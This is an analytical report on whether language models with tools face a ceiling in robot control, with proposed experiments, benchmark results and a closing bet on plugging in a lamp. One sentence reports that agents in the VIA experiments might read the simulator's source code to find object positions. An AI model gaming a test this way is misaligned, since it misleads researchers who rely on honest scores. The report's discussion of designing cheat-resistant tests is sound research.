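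The timing errors weaken one common reason for believing in a ceiling, which is that models have barely improved at a task and therefore can't do it. That inference would have been terrible for MATH in 2021, when the best score was 6.9%, and for the T-shirt that models failed to unfold 143 times before one succeeded. Someone who believes in a ceiling only because current models are clumsy should therefore take the record seriously. The record has less force against someone who believes the camera images lack the necessary information, because that argument doesn't depend on how often models have failed.

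Counting only settled predictions can also make "never" claims look less reliable than they are. A prediction that something won't happen before 2030 can turn out right or wrong, but a prediction that it will never happen can only turn out wrong or stay open. The failure rate among settled "never" claims is therefore 100%, even if most "never" claims are true. A fair estimate has to include the open claims, which means deciding how long a claim must survive before it counts as probably right.

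### Does a theorem belong on the list?

Some limits on robot control are theorems, such as Leong and Doyle's limit on balancing a pole with a delay. No language model will overturn a theorem, so these limits shouldn't be grouped with LeCun's remark about the table, which was a prediction.

Yet conclusions that people draw from theorems do fall. The classic case in AI is *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. They studied simple networks that add up weighted inputs and switch on if the total is above zero. The simplest such network, a single unit, can't even tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The proof takes a few lines. Let the inputs x and y be 0 or 1, and let the unit switch on when

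ax + by + c > 0

It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so c ≤ 0, and when both are 1, so a + b + c ≤ 0. Adding these gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0. It also has to switch on when only x is 1, so a + c > 0, and when only y is 1, so b + c > 0. Adding these gives a + b + 2c > 0, which contradicts the first sum.

Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorem still holds, but it applies only to networks with a single layer. A second layer lets a network detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects "at least one input is on", another detects "both are on", and a third switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that larger networks could do such things, but suspected that studying them would not lead to much. Many readers took their book as a verdict on neural networks in general, which proved badly wrong once researchers built networks the theorem didn't cover.

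The same thing could happen with delay. The theorem about the pole gives a limit for a controller with a given delay. It shows that language models will never balance a pole only if we also assume that their calls will keep taking seconds and that the model must make each correction itself. Those assumptions are claims about technology, and the record is a good reason not to be too sure of them. Model calls may get faster, and a model that writes a balancing program doesn't have to make the corrections itself. But if the delay stays at five seconds and the model makes every correction, past surprises give no reason to expect a better model to balance the pole.

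The training argument doesn't rest on a theorem, so the induction from past surprises applies to it more fully. Its claim that text doesn't contain enough about the physical world is empirical, and one confident version of that claim has already failed on a question about a table. The channel argument rests partly on the data processing inequality, which is exact, and partly on the claim that skilled movement needs more information than a message can carry, which has to come from measurements of robots and people. The induction is a reason to doubt each of those measurements and assumptions, but not the inequality.

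## Which tests could tell the two views apart?

Past surprises are a reason to doubt that a limit will last, but they don't show where a particular robot's limit comes from. A robot that can't insert a plug may have a clumsy gripper, a badly placed camera, too few commands, a slow model or a model with poor judgement. A good test changes one of these and keeps the rest the same. It also needs a possible result that only one view predicts.

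### Put a person in the model's place

In one test, a person would sit at a screen with exactly the same information and controls as the language model. For RoboDojo, the person would see the same text and still images and act by typing `move_eef` calls. Zhang and colleagues kept all earlier text in the model's context but only the images from the last two turns, so the person shouldn't be able to scroll back to older images either.

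According to the training argument, language models lack a feel for objects that people already have. If people who have practised with the model's interface get stuck where the model does, the interface is probably the limit, and a more skilled model probably won't help much. If they do far better, the interface is good enough and the limit is in the model.

If a person succeeds, that proves the task is possible through those commands. Failure is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that people are bad at typing coordinates, which a machine might do well. The people in such a test should therefore get practice, a calculator and as much time as they like.

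Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, ran a version of this test for a language model that instructs a learned policy. A high-level model chose a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread", about once a second, and the VLA π0 carried it out. The researchers then replaced the high-level model with an expert who typed the commands they thought most likely to work. Each method had 20 trials per task, and the evaluator didn't know which method was running. Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) gives the scores for task progress, the share of objects that ended up where they should:

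| Who chose the commands for π0 | Clearing a table | Making a sandwich | Grocery shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (π0 got the user's request directly) | 61% | 42% | 28% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 56% | 72% | 64% |
| A small model trained for the job | 77% | 80% | 85% | 81% |
| An expert person | 82% | 92% | 93% | 89% |

GPT-4o's average was 36 points below a perfect score, and the gap shrank to 11 points when a human expert chose the commands instead. The remaining gap presumably comes from π0, the robot or the limits of short commands. Shi and colleagues conclude that the failures came more from reasoning than from movement. Only 30% of GPT-4o's commands fitted the scene and the user's wishes, and one was "pick up bermuda triangle". The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because GPT-4o had to choose from a list of common commands while the expert could type anything.

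The small trained model came within 8 points of the expert while sending the same kind of short command. So on these tasks, most of the improvement came from choosing better words rather than from a wider channel. But π0 supplied the dexterity, and the result doesn't show whether a person could insert a tube by typing coordinates.

An easier variant replaces only the model's plan. *VIA* describes an interface that lets a language model control a robot directly, based on one that people used to record demonstrations. The researchers wrote out how they would do five simulated tasks, with example hand positions, and gave the models these notes. Success rose from 62% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 68% to 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 50 attempts per condition, both gains could be due to chance. Many of the remaining failures came from poor aim, which a better plan doesn't fix.

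### Let a person steer the robot with full video

The same person should also operate the robot remotely, with continuous video and controls that follow their hands, to show what the hardware allows. In one Robocurve test, nine models almost never stood a bottle up, but the arm was nearly at full stretch. A few minutes of remote control could have shown how much of the failure came from the set-up.

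This test is most informative when compared with the typing test, because neither view implies much about its result alone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a person succeeds in 95% of attempts with full video and 60% by typing tool calls, while the language model succeeds in 40%. The hardware then accounts for 5 points of the model's shortfall, the interface for up to 35 and the model for at least 20. To get above 60%, a better model would have to use the interface better than a person can. People who expect a ceiling should predict that the two human scores will be far apart and that models will never get far past the lower one.

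Companies that train policies on remote-controlled demonstrations have already done part of this, since every successful recording proves that the hardware can do the task. The recordings behind Physical Intelligence's results on Holson's household challenges are an example. But successful recordings don't give a success rate unless someone also counted the failures.

The operator should see only the robot's camera feed. Researchers can then add the model's other handicaps one at a time, first replacing the video with still images, then allowing one command every ten seconds, then requiring commands to be typed as numbers. If the success rate collapses at one step, the handicap added there is the one to fix.

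### Improve the model, then widen the channel

In one test, researchers first keep the controller and the interface fixed and try better and better language models. They then keep one model and widen what it can send to the controller, from words to coordinates, then target images, then a learned internal code. If there is a ceiling, performance eventually stops improving with better models but still improves with a wider interface. If there isn't, performance keeps improving with better models even when the interface stays narrow.

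The last step is hard to do cleanly because training a model to use an internal code changes the model. Companies also rarely give outsiders access to the internal numbers of their best models, so for those models the comparison would probably have to stop at images.

*VIA* comes close to this design, with two interfaces instead of four channels. Both let the model set the gripper's position and orientation and open or close it, and show the same camera images and 3D view. With the bare interface, the robot moves as soon as the model sets a target. With the richer one, the model can first check what is at a given point, place a virtual gripper in the scene, look at it from several angles and adjust it. The richer interface therefore gives the model more information before it sends the final command, without adding information to the command itself.

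Five models used both interfaces on six simulated tasks, including turning a stove knob, fitting a nut over a peg and balancing two blocks on a third. Each percentage comes from 60 attempts. The last column compares the odds of success:

| Model | Bare interface | Richer interface | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.7% | 38.3% | 9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 65.0% | 26 times |
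| Claude Fable 5 | 23.3% | 85.0% | 19 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 73.3% | 8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 100% | about 10 times |

Astra succeeded in 93.3% of attempts with the bare interface. Four other models scored 25% or less with it, and the richer interface raised their scores by 32 to 62 points. Without Astra's result in the last row, a reasonable observer could have concluded that the bare interface imposed a ceiling.

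A large gain from a better interface doesn't by itself show that there is a ceiling. More capable models also have to do no better than earlier ones with the old interface, and even then the next model may improve. The case for a ceiling gets stronger each time a clearly more capable model fails to improve on earlier results with the old interface.

Astra's result also shows how percentages can understate an improvement. The richer interface added only 7 points, but that brought Astra to 100%, so it couldn't have added more. A score of 100% has infinite odds, so the table's "about 10 times" is a rough estimate, made with the standard correction of adding half a success and half a failure to each of Astra's results. By this estimate, the richer interface helped Astra about as much as it helped the other GPT models. But Astra's results with and without it differ by only four attempts, which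 could easily be luck.

All six tasks allow the model to finish processing before the system has to act. The researchers say their system isn't suitable for dynamic tasks such as catching a ball, so these results don't show whether there is a ceiling on fast movement.

### Keep the clock running

Most simulators pause while the language model thinks. Researchers could instead keep the simulation running and vary its speed. Let s be the number of simulated seconds that pass for each second the model spends thinking. The simulation pauses during thinking at s = 0 and runs in real time at s = 1. At s = 0.1, the model gets the same results as one that thinks ten times as fast in real time, so this test can show what the model would achieve on faster computers before anyone builds them.

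If delay is the limit, success should be high when the world is paused while the model thinks, and fall as the clock speeds up. If the model has poor judgement or poor aim, it will fail even with the world paused. To separate the two views, researchers need to compare models with the same delay. People who expect a ceiling should predict that success on unpredictable tasks collapses at about the same clock speed for all of them. People who don't expect one should predict that better models can handle a faster clock, for example by planning ahead or writing a controller that reacts for them.

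Slowing the clock also lets the model send more commands per simulated second, so the test changes bandwidth as well as delay. Rounding the model's coordinates to fewer digits at a fixed clock speed would change only bandwidth.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a prototype that SenseNova's team built. It simulates a one-bedroom apartment with working appliances, flowing water and food that cooks and burns. GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot there using only the robot's own sensors and no demonstrations. The clock kept running while the model computed its next command, and the robot continued with the previous one. The instructions described what a person needed, such as breakfast before leaving the house, but didn't list the steps.

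The team reports three findings:

- **Astra lost track of everything except the object it was handling.** While tidying a desk, it knocked things to the floor and pushed the monitor with the robot's elbow. After putting milk away, it left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes.
- **It couldn't work out unfamiliar fixtures or where the robot should stand.** It held the refrigerator door open with one arm, but the door blocked the other arm from reaching the bacon. It also kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed.
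- **It acted on observations that were out of date.** This is how it charred the egg.

Of these five failures, only the egg is clearly due to delay. Pausing the clock wouldn't have moved the robot to a better place for reaching the bacon or shown the model how the tap worked, though less water would have spilled. The researchers ran only a few episodes and didn't vary the clock speed, so the prototype can't yet show how much a faster model would help.

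Scoring is also difficult. The refrigerator was closed by the end of the episode, so a check of the final state would have missed the problem. The researchers propose scoring the whole episode and continuing to watch after the robot reports that it has finished. In their example, toast alone earns 0.5 credit, egg and toast earn 0.8, and adding coffee earns the full 1.0. The credit starts to fall after 15 minutes, when the resident has to leave, and reaches zero at 30. The robot also has to close the refrigerator within a minute and turn off an empty burner within two.

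If the clock follows the model's real thinking time, scores depend on the computers and on how busy the company's service is. Some researchers instead advance the clock by a fixed amount for each token the model writes. This doesn't reproduce a real robot's delays, but it is repeatable, which matters more for comparing models at a chosen delay. On a physical robot, the best substitute is to run the same model at different speeds, as Robocurve did with the normal and ultrafast versions of Astra.

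### Sort new tasks before anyone tries them

Researchers can sort the tasks before any model tries them, so that nobody can explain every failure afterward by saying that the task needed fast reactions or a delicate touch. They could sort the tasks separately by the reaction time required, such as 10 seconds, 1 second or a tenth of a second, and by the precision required, such as 10 mm, 1 mm or 0.1 mm.

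Researchers can measure the reaction time a task requires without using a language model, by adding delay to a controller that already does the task until it starts to fail. To test precision, they can use the same peg with holes of different sizes. The events that require a fast reaction also have to be unpredictable, such as a conveyor belt stopping at random, because a belt that moves steadily tests planning instead.

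People who expect a ceiling should say in advance which cells of this grid will stay near zero for every model, while people who don't should predict that the values in those cells will rise as models improve. Both sides probably agree about slow tasks with plenty of room for error, so running many trials on those would be of little use.

The tasks should be new because a company may have trained its models on older ones. They also have to be hard to cheat on. In the *VIA* experiments, the researchers blocked general access to files after finding that agents might read the simulator's source code to look up where the objects were.

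*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 household tasks by the kind of contact they require. Level 1 tasks involve placing or lining up an object. Level 2 tasks add controlled force during one continuous contact, as in pulling out a drawer or wiping a whiteboard. Level 3 tasks also require the robot to let go and make contact again partway through, as in unscrewing a bottle cap. Sweeping blocks into a dustpan is Level 2 if they are already heaped at its edge, but Level 3 if they are scattered.

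GPT-6 Astra tried each task three times with real robot arms and three times in a matching simulation:

| Level | Tasks | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Place or line up | 5 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| 2. Control force | 7 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3. Control force and change contact | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The levels fell in the expected order, but some individual tasks didn't fit. Astra never hung up a hat successfully, which is a Level 1 task, but it poured marbles successfully every time, which is Level 2. Yu and colleagues say the levels describe physical demands and aren't a strict order of difficulty.

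The zeros at Level 3 could reflect a ceiling or a model that isn't good enough yet. A ceiling would fit the setup, because the model received no force readings and its gripper command set how far apart the fingers were, not how hard they squeezed. But twelve failures on the real robot are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22%, if all four tasks were equally hard. Researchers could learn more by running newer models on the same tasks and giving Astra a force sensor.

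The real and simulated results agreed fairly well. Ten of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in both, and the other six differed by one. This is a loose check because each task had only three trials, but it suggests that researchers could run most of the trials in simulation, at least for tasks without fast movement. Yu and colleagues didn't sort their tasks by reaction time, so the reaction-time half of the grid needs its own test.

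### Levelling off, or only slowing down?

Success rates always slow down as they approach 100%, so researchers need a way to distinguish this from a ceiling. They can fit two curves to the scores of successive models. Let x measure how capable a model is, using a test that has nothing to do with robots. Without a ceiling, the usual curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

where the data determine a and b. With a ceiling at c, it becomes

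p = c / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For the curve without a ceiling, they equal a + bx, a straight line. With a ceiling c, they level off at ln(c / (1 − c)).

In this invented example, each model is better than the last by the same amount, and the second curve has a ceiling of 75%:

| Model | No ceiling | Log-odds | Ceiling at 75% | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
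| 1 | 20% | −1.39 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 2 | 33% | −0.69 | 36% | −0.56 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.00 | 53% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.69 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.39 | 71% | 0.88 |
| 6 | 89% | 2.08 | 73% | 1.01 |

Both sets of percentages rise more slowly towards the end. In log-odds, the curve without a ceiling keeps rising by 0.69 with each model, while the other rises by less each time. But through the fourth model, the two curves are never more than about 3 percentage points apart, so they are hard to distinguish from those early scores alone. Robocurve has the same problem because it has so few record scores.

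The curve with a ceiling will nearly always fit at least as well as the one without, because it has an extra number to adjust. A fairer test is to fit both curves to older models' results and see which better predicts the next model's. Researchers should also fit each type of task separately. If a quarter of the tasks are impossible and models eventually master the rest, the average levels off at 75%, even though no single task has a ceiling there.

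With VIA's bare interface, the log-odds were −2.6 for GPT-5.6 Terra, −1.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra. The increase from one model to the next grew from 1.5 to 3.7 rather than levelling off, but three models are far too few for a reliable curve.

### How many trials it takes

To tell a success rate p1 from a success rate p2, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

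trials. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which researchers call 80% power. For 60% and 75%:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

So each condition needs about 150 trials. The same formula gives the smallest improvement on 60% that a given number of trials can reliably detect:

| Trials per condition | Smallest detectable improvement |
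|---|---|
| 20 | From 60% to 94% |
| 50 | From 60% to 84% |
| 150 | From 60% to 75% |
| 1,470 | From 60% to 65% |

With three trials per condition, the difference isn't significant at the 5% level even if one condition succeeds every time and the other always fails. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* notes that researchers usually run too few robot trials to separate policies reliably. Starting both conditions from the same scenes can reduce the number of trials needed, because differences between scenes cancel out.

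The formula also assumes the trials are independent, which they aren't if a model writes one program and researchers run it 150 times. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write programs for a simulated humanoid, with three sessions for each task. When the model had extra robotics tools, its programs for stacking blocks averaged 6.3% success, but the best session reached 19%, so the other two must have been close to zero. Researchers would learn more here from extra sessions than from running the same three programs more often.

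Testing five models with four channels, at 150 trials per combination, would take 3,000 trials. In the VIA experiments, a successful attempt cost an average of $2.40 to $16.30, depending on the model, so model calls alone might cost tens of thousands of dollars. A simulator can run many trials at once, but a single physical robot that took 20 minutes per trial would need 1,000 hours.

### Results that should change people's minds

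These results would apply only to the interface, tasks and time limits tested. Both sides should agree on the table before the trials, so that neither can reinterpret an unwelcome result.

| Test | Should make a ceiling seem more likely | Should make a ceiling seem less likely |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses the model's tools | Practised people get stuck where the model does | People do far better than the model |
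| A person steers with full video | The person succeeds easily, but fails when typing tool calls | The person does about as well when typing tool calls |
| Better models, then wider channels | Several clearly better models gain nothing, but a wider channel helps | Each better model keeps gaining through the narrow channel |
| Running clock | Success collapses at the same clock speed for all models with the same delay | Better models handle a faster clock with the same delay |
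| Tasks sorted in advance | The cells named beforehand stay near zero from model to model | Those cells fill in as models improve |
| Curve fitting | The curve with a ceiling predicts the next models better | Log-odds keep rising in a straight line |

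## Why a successful or failed demonstration rarely settles it

Most people's evidence about robots comes from a video of one attempt rather than a planned experiment. A single attempt can settle some arguments, but a success settles different ones than a failure does.

### What one attempt can prove

One genuine success refutes the claim that a task is impossible, however many earlier attempts failed. When GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded a T-shirt, it showed that the task was possible through that interface.

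The same success is very weak evidence against levelling off. Suppose one person thinks a model is stuck at 60% on some task and another thinks it succeeds 80% of the time. One success is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times as likely if the second person is right, so an observer who thought the two views equally likely should now give the second only a 57% chance. Ten successes in a row would bring the odds to about 18 to 1 in its favour.

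A failure usually proves less than a success. "A language model with tools can do this" means that some model can do it with some harness and time limit, so a failure rules out only the combination that failed. In one test, Zhang and colleagues hid every camera view from GPT-6 Astra except the one on the right wrist and asked it to pick up a corkscrew. Astra used 15 calls to rule out a quadcopter, a wrench and a tape measure before it found the corkscrew, and the attempt failed after 25 calls. With a larger budget, it succeeded in the same scene in 38 calls, using the right arm as a camera and grasping with the left hand. The original limit was 100 calls, so the first attempt presumably ran out of simulator steps.

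The asymmetry is reversed for claims about reliability. One failure refutes "this robot always clears the table", but no number of successes can prove it.

### Whose skill was it?

A success also has to be credited to something, which is hard when the language model's tool is itself a skilled policy. Fang and colleagues compared three kinds of system on 26 RoboDojo tasks:

| System | New scenes | Memory | Open-ended instructions | Average |
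|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Language model that writes its own programs | 10.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 30.8% |
| Language model with a retrained policy | 62.5% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 69.2% |

In new scenes, the policy and the language model each did badly alone, and their scores add up to less than half of the combined system's 62.5%. The comparison is loose, because the policy in the combined system was trained differently and the two language-model systems used different harnesses. Still, there is no obvious way to divide the combined score between the parts.

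If any tool is allowed, there is no ceiling by definition, because someone could give the model a `fold_towel` command that starts a policy trained to fold towels, or a command that calls a human operator. The ceiling is trivial if no tools are allowed, since text alone doesn't move anything.

Tests of direct control avoid this problem by ruling out learned policies, but that leaves out most of the systems that people are likely to use. For those systems, a workable rule would have four parts:

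1. A tool is acceptable if it existed before anyone chose the test task and nobody made it for that task.
2. The researchers also report how well the tools do without the language model, and credit the model only with the improvement.
3. Anything the model builds during the test counts as its own work, provided the time and money it spends count too.
4. Nobody helps after the attempt starts.

This rule allows inverse kinematics and a controller that the model writes itself. It excludes policies that researchers fine-tuned on the benchmark's own tasks, and so excludes the 69.2% on RoboDojo and the same team's 98.4% on RoboTwin. Those results are good evidence about what engineers can build around a language model, but weaker evidence about what the model could do with a new chore. The first part of the rule still requires some judgement. If a policy learned to fold shirts, for example, people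 could disagree about whether towels are a new task, so they should decide before the test.

### Help the viewer doesn't see

The most extreme kind of hidden help is a person steering the robot. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at an event in Burbank, California. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), the robots walked by themselves, but people elsewhere controlled some of their other actions. Elon Musk didn't mention this on the webcast. He had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, too late to get the software ready. Gene Munster, an investor who follows the company, said afterwards that he had been "fooled".

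Failures can be just as misleading. In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus robot handing out water in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. The gesture looked like a person taking off a headset, so some viewers guessed that a remote operator had taken one off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that the cause is still unknown and that Tesla did not immediately comment. Musk has said that AI alone controlled the robot in other performances, including a kung fu display. If the viewers' guess about Miami is right, the fall is not evidence about the robot's AI.

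1X was open about the remote control of its household humanoid, Neo. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it in October 2025, Neo took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person with a VR headset was controlling it, as Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) recounts. The two minutes therefore measure what a person could do through that robot, and it would be unfair to blame them on AI. 1X now offers remote control as Expert Mode. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the owner has to give the operator access, and that rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control.

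It is hard to say how common undisclosed remote control is. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says in *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* that most humanoids people see are either remotely controlled or limited to very specific routines. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation that found people frequently steering robots that looked autonomous. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked the labels on ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, labelled the robot autonomous, one had a partial label, five had none, and the site couldn't check the last. The sample is small, and a missing label doesn't mean a person was steering.

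Smooth, fast movement isn't a reliable sign of autonomy either. In November 2026, Unitree showed humanoids copying their operators' punches and a somersault with a delay of about 80 milliseconds, according to UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian*. Someone who saw only the robot could easily think it was acting autonomously.

Most of these robots aren't run by language models with tools, so they aren't direct evidence about the ceiling. Researchers who test language models usually disclose the help they give, but a headline number can leave it out. For example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at three out of three grasps with many-jointed hands, but it relied on scripts that a person had written. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the prompt explained the scoring and advised the model to use an idle arm's camera when it needed a better view. Astra did this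 while trying to insert a tube, which would look like its own idea to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

A simulator can also help by ending an attempt as soon as the task is complete, so an attempt that continues is a sign that something is wrong. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a jigsaw task in which Astra reported that all four pieces were in place, then kept adjusting them when the attempt didn't end. The hint didn't help, because Astra pulled the pieces apart again. A person judged the outcome on the team's real robots, but a home robot would often have to judge it alone.

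### Tests the robot has practised

In October 2026, Musk dismissed competitors' videos of complicated-looking robot demonstrations as "canned" and said a real test would show the robot something it had never seen, according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*. The same criticism applies to some academic benchmarks.

LIBERO, for years the most common test for VLAs, uses the same tasks for training and testing, and moves the objects so little between the two that the change is hard to see. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes and tested three policies that scored above 90% on the original. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty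 spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still reached for the salad dressing.

The policies had largely memorised the layout of the objects and a movement to match. On one set of tasks, moving the objects reduced the success rate of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, and that of the newer π0.5 to 38%. A policy could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when the instruction combined the two. Fang and colleagues found a milder form of the problem on RoboTwin, where π0.5 on its own succeeded in 85.8% of attempts in clean scenes like those it had trained on, and in 40.0% in randomised scenes.

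These results make it risky to treat a high score as proof of a general skill, but the scores of zero did not mark a limit for robots in general. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored above 95% on the LIBERO family of tests, including LIBERO-PRO, after preparing on the benchmarks and with more steps allowed.

Preparation may also have made Astra look more capable than it is. RoboDojo has no demonstrations for its open-ended tasks, so Astra had to use notes from the other task groups. The open-ended tasks had the lowest success rate of the five groups. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where Astra had no demonstrations for any task, the open-ended tasks had the second-highest success rate. Demonstrations and extra steps evidently helped much more on the tasks that Astra had been able to study.

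### When trying again is free

A simulated robot can usually try again at no cost. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, does irreversible damage with probability q, and otherwise leaves everything as it was. With unlimited tries, only the tries that end the attempt matter, so the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + q)

Suppose each try has a probability p of succeeding and a probability q of breaking something that ends the task. If q is 0, even a model that succeeds on 1% of its tries will eventually complete the task. With p at 20% and q at 5%, the chance of success can't exceed 80%, however long the robot keeps trying. If q rises to 20%, the limit is 50%. A robot's success rate can therefore level off because the robot breaks things, even if its interface can express every movement the task needs. A more careful model or a softer gripper would raise that limit.

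Simulated objects can also spill or fall out of reach, but physical robots can fail in other ways. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a robot hand's finger joints stalled under load as Astra repeatedly tried to grasp something. Astra couldn't measure the strain directly and relied on a temperature limit it had set for itself. The attempt stopped when the hand reached that limit, 62 °C. Another arm was folding thin cloth when its gripper touched the table. The arm shut itself down, and Astra couldn't restart it.

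A robot can succeed at a task and still take too long. On LIBERO-Long++, a simulated test of longer tasks, Astra succeeded more than 97% of the time under the standard step limit, but each attempt took nearly an hour. On the still longer LIBERO-Ultra-Long, an attempt took nearly two hours and used about nine million tokens, which cost roughly $9. Someone who counts only successes would call the first benchmark solved, even though Astra would be too slow for a user who needs the robot to finish within ten minutes.

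### Two successes out of three

Small samples leave a wide range of possible success rates. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n trials, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here is what it gives for Astra's results on real robots, assuming that all trials of a task are equally hard:

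| Task | Successes | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handling an object with a humanoid | 2 of 3 | 21% to 94% |
| Folding cloth with one of the arms | 2 of 4 | 15% to 85% |
| Finding things with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 | 22% to 59% |
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 74% to 99% |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 | 0% to 26% |

The humanoid result could have come from a robot that usually fails or one that almost always succeeds. The plug result rules out a reliable robot but not one that succeeds a fifth of the time. It also pools three robots, so one of them could succeed more often than the range indicates.

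Published videos have the further problem that somebody chose them. If a robot succeeds with probability p and a company films k attempts, the chance of getting at least one good take is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A robot that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A video of that success would show that the task is possible, but viewers would probably assume a much higher success rate.

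Showing that a robot is reliable takes far more trials than any stage demonstration includes. If a robot succeeds n times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A claim of 99% reliability therefore requires about 300 successes in a row, and a claim of 99.9% requires about 3,000.

### Changing the question afterwards

Both sides can also reinterpret a result once they know it. For example, Astra folded a towel successfully but very slowly. People who expect a ceiling can say that skilled folding has to be quick, and people who don't can say that speed is a separate problem. If a learned policy had done the folding, those who expect a ceiling could say that the language model didn't really do it, and those who don't could say that calling a policy is just using a tool. After a failure, people who don't expect a ceiling can ask for another camera, more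 time or a newer model.

Any of these replies may be reasonable, but someone who can choose among them after seeing the result never has to admit being wrong. The definition of a language model can also shift. If a company adds robot recordings to a general model's training data, one side can call the result a VLA while the other calls it the next language model.

Even what counts as success can be unclear. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* discusses a bacon-cooking task from BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated chores. The simulator counts bacon as cooked if it has ever been hot enough, so burnt bacon passes, and the goal doesn't require the robot to turn off the stove. In another benchmark, the robot has to put three condiments in a box and fails if the soy sauce or vinegar isn't upright, although the instruction doesn't mention this. Criticism of these checks would be fair,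 but it would be more convincing if critics had made it before the trials.

### A claim that both sides could accept

Demonstrations do count as evidence when people fix the task, time limit, tools and number of trials beforehand. RoboDojo came out in July 2026, two months before GPT-6 Astra, and specified 50 attempts at each task. Astra's 22.5% on RoboDojo is therefore much better evidence than a video, even though Astra's prompt contained information that the competing policies lacked.

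A good claim for testing a ceiling would concern a task that one side expects to stay out of reach. Inserting a plug is a reasonable choice, because Astra has failed at it every time and because people who think tight fits require a sense of force should expect later models to fail too. In full, the claim could read:

> By 31 December 2027, a general-purpose language model will plug in a low-voltage lamp in at least 80 of 100 trials, under these conditions:
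>
> - Anyone can pay to use the model, and nobody has changed its weights for the test.
> - The robot has two arms with ordinary grippers, three colour cameras, and no force or touch sensors. A person steering the same robot by remote control has already succeeded in at least 95 of 100 trials.
> - The model may set the position, orientation and opening of each hand, and may write programs that do so. No other learned software takes part.
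> - The organisers use five plugs with differently shaped bodies, for 20 trials each, and keep them secret until the day of the test. A computer picks each plug's starting position at random.
> - A trial succeeds if the lamp comes on within 10 minutes, including the model's processing time, and stays on for 10 seconds after the gripper lets go.
> - Nobody helps the robot or the model during a trial. A trial fails if the robot shuts down, overheats or breaks something before those 10 seconds are up.
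> - Each developer enters one model, registers its prompt and code beforehand, and gets one set of 100 trials. The organisers publish unedited video of every trial.

The lamp makes it easy to judge success. An AI judge would be less reliable. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* cites work in which such judges reached at most 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

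With 100 trials, luck matters much less. A model with a true success rate of 70% would succeed at least 80 times in less than 2% of tests, while one with a true rate of 90% would almost always do so. The limit of one model per developer matters because if ten different models with a true rate of 70% took the test, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one passed by luck.

If a model passes, people who thought plugging something in required force readings should give up that claim, at least for plugs like these, but they could still expect a ceiling on opening jars or bathing a dog. If every model fails, people who expected success by the end of 2027 were wrong about the date, but a later model might still pass. A score of 3 out of 100 would mean that the forecast was wrong but the task is possible.
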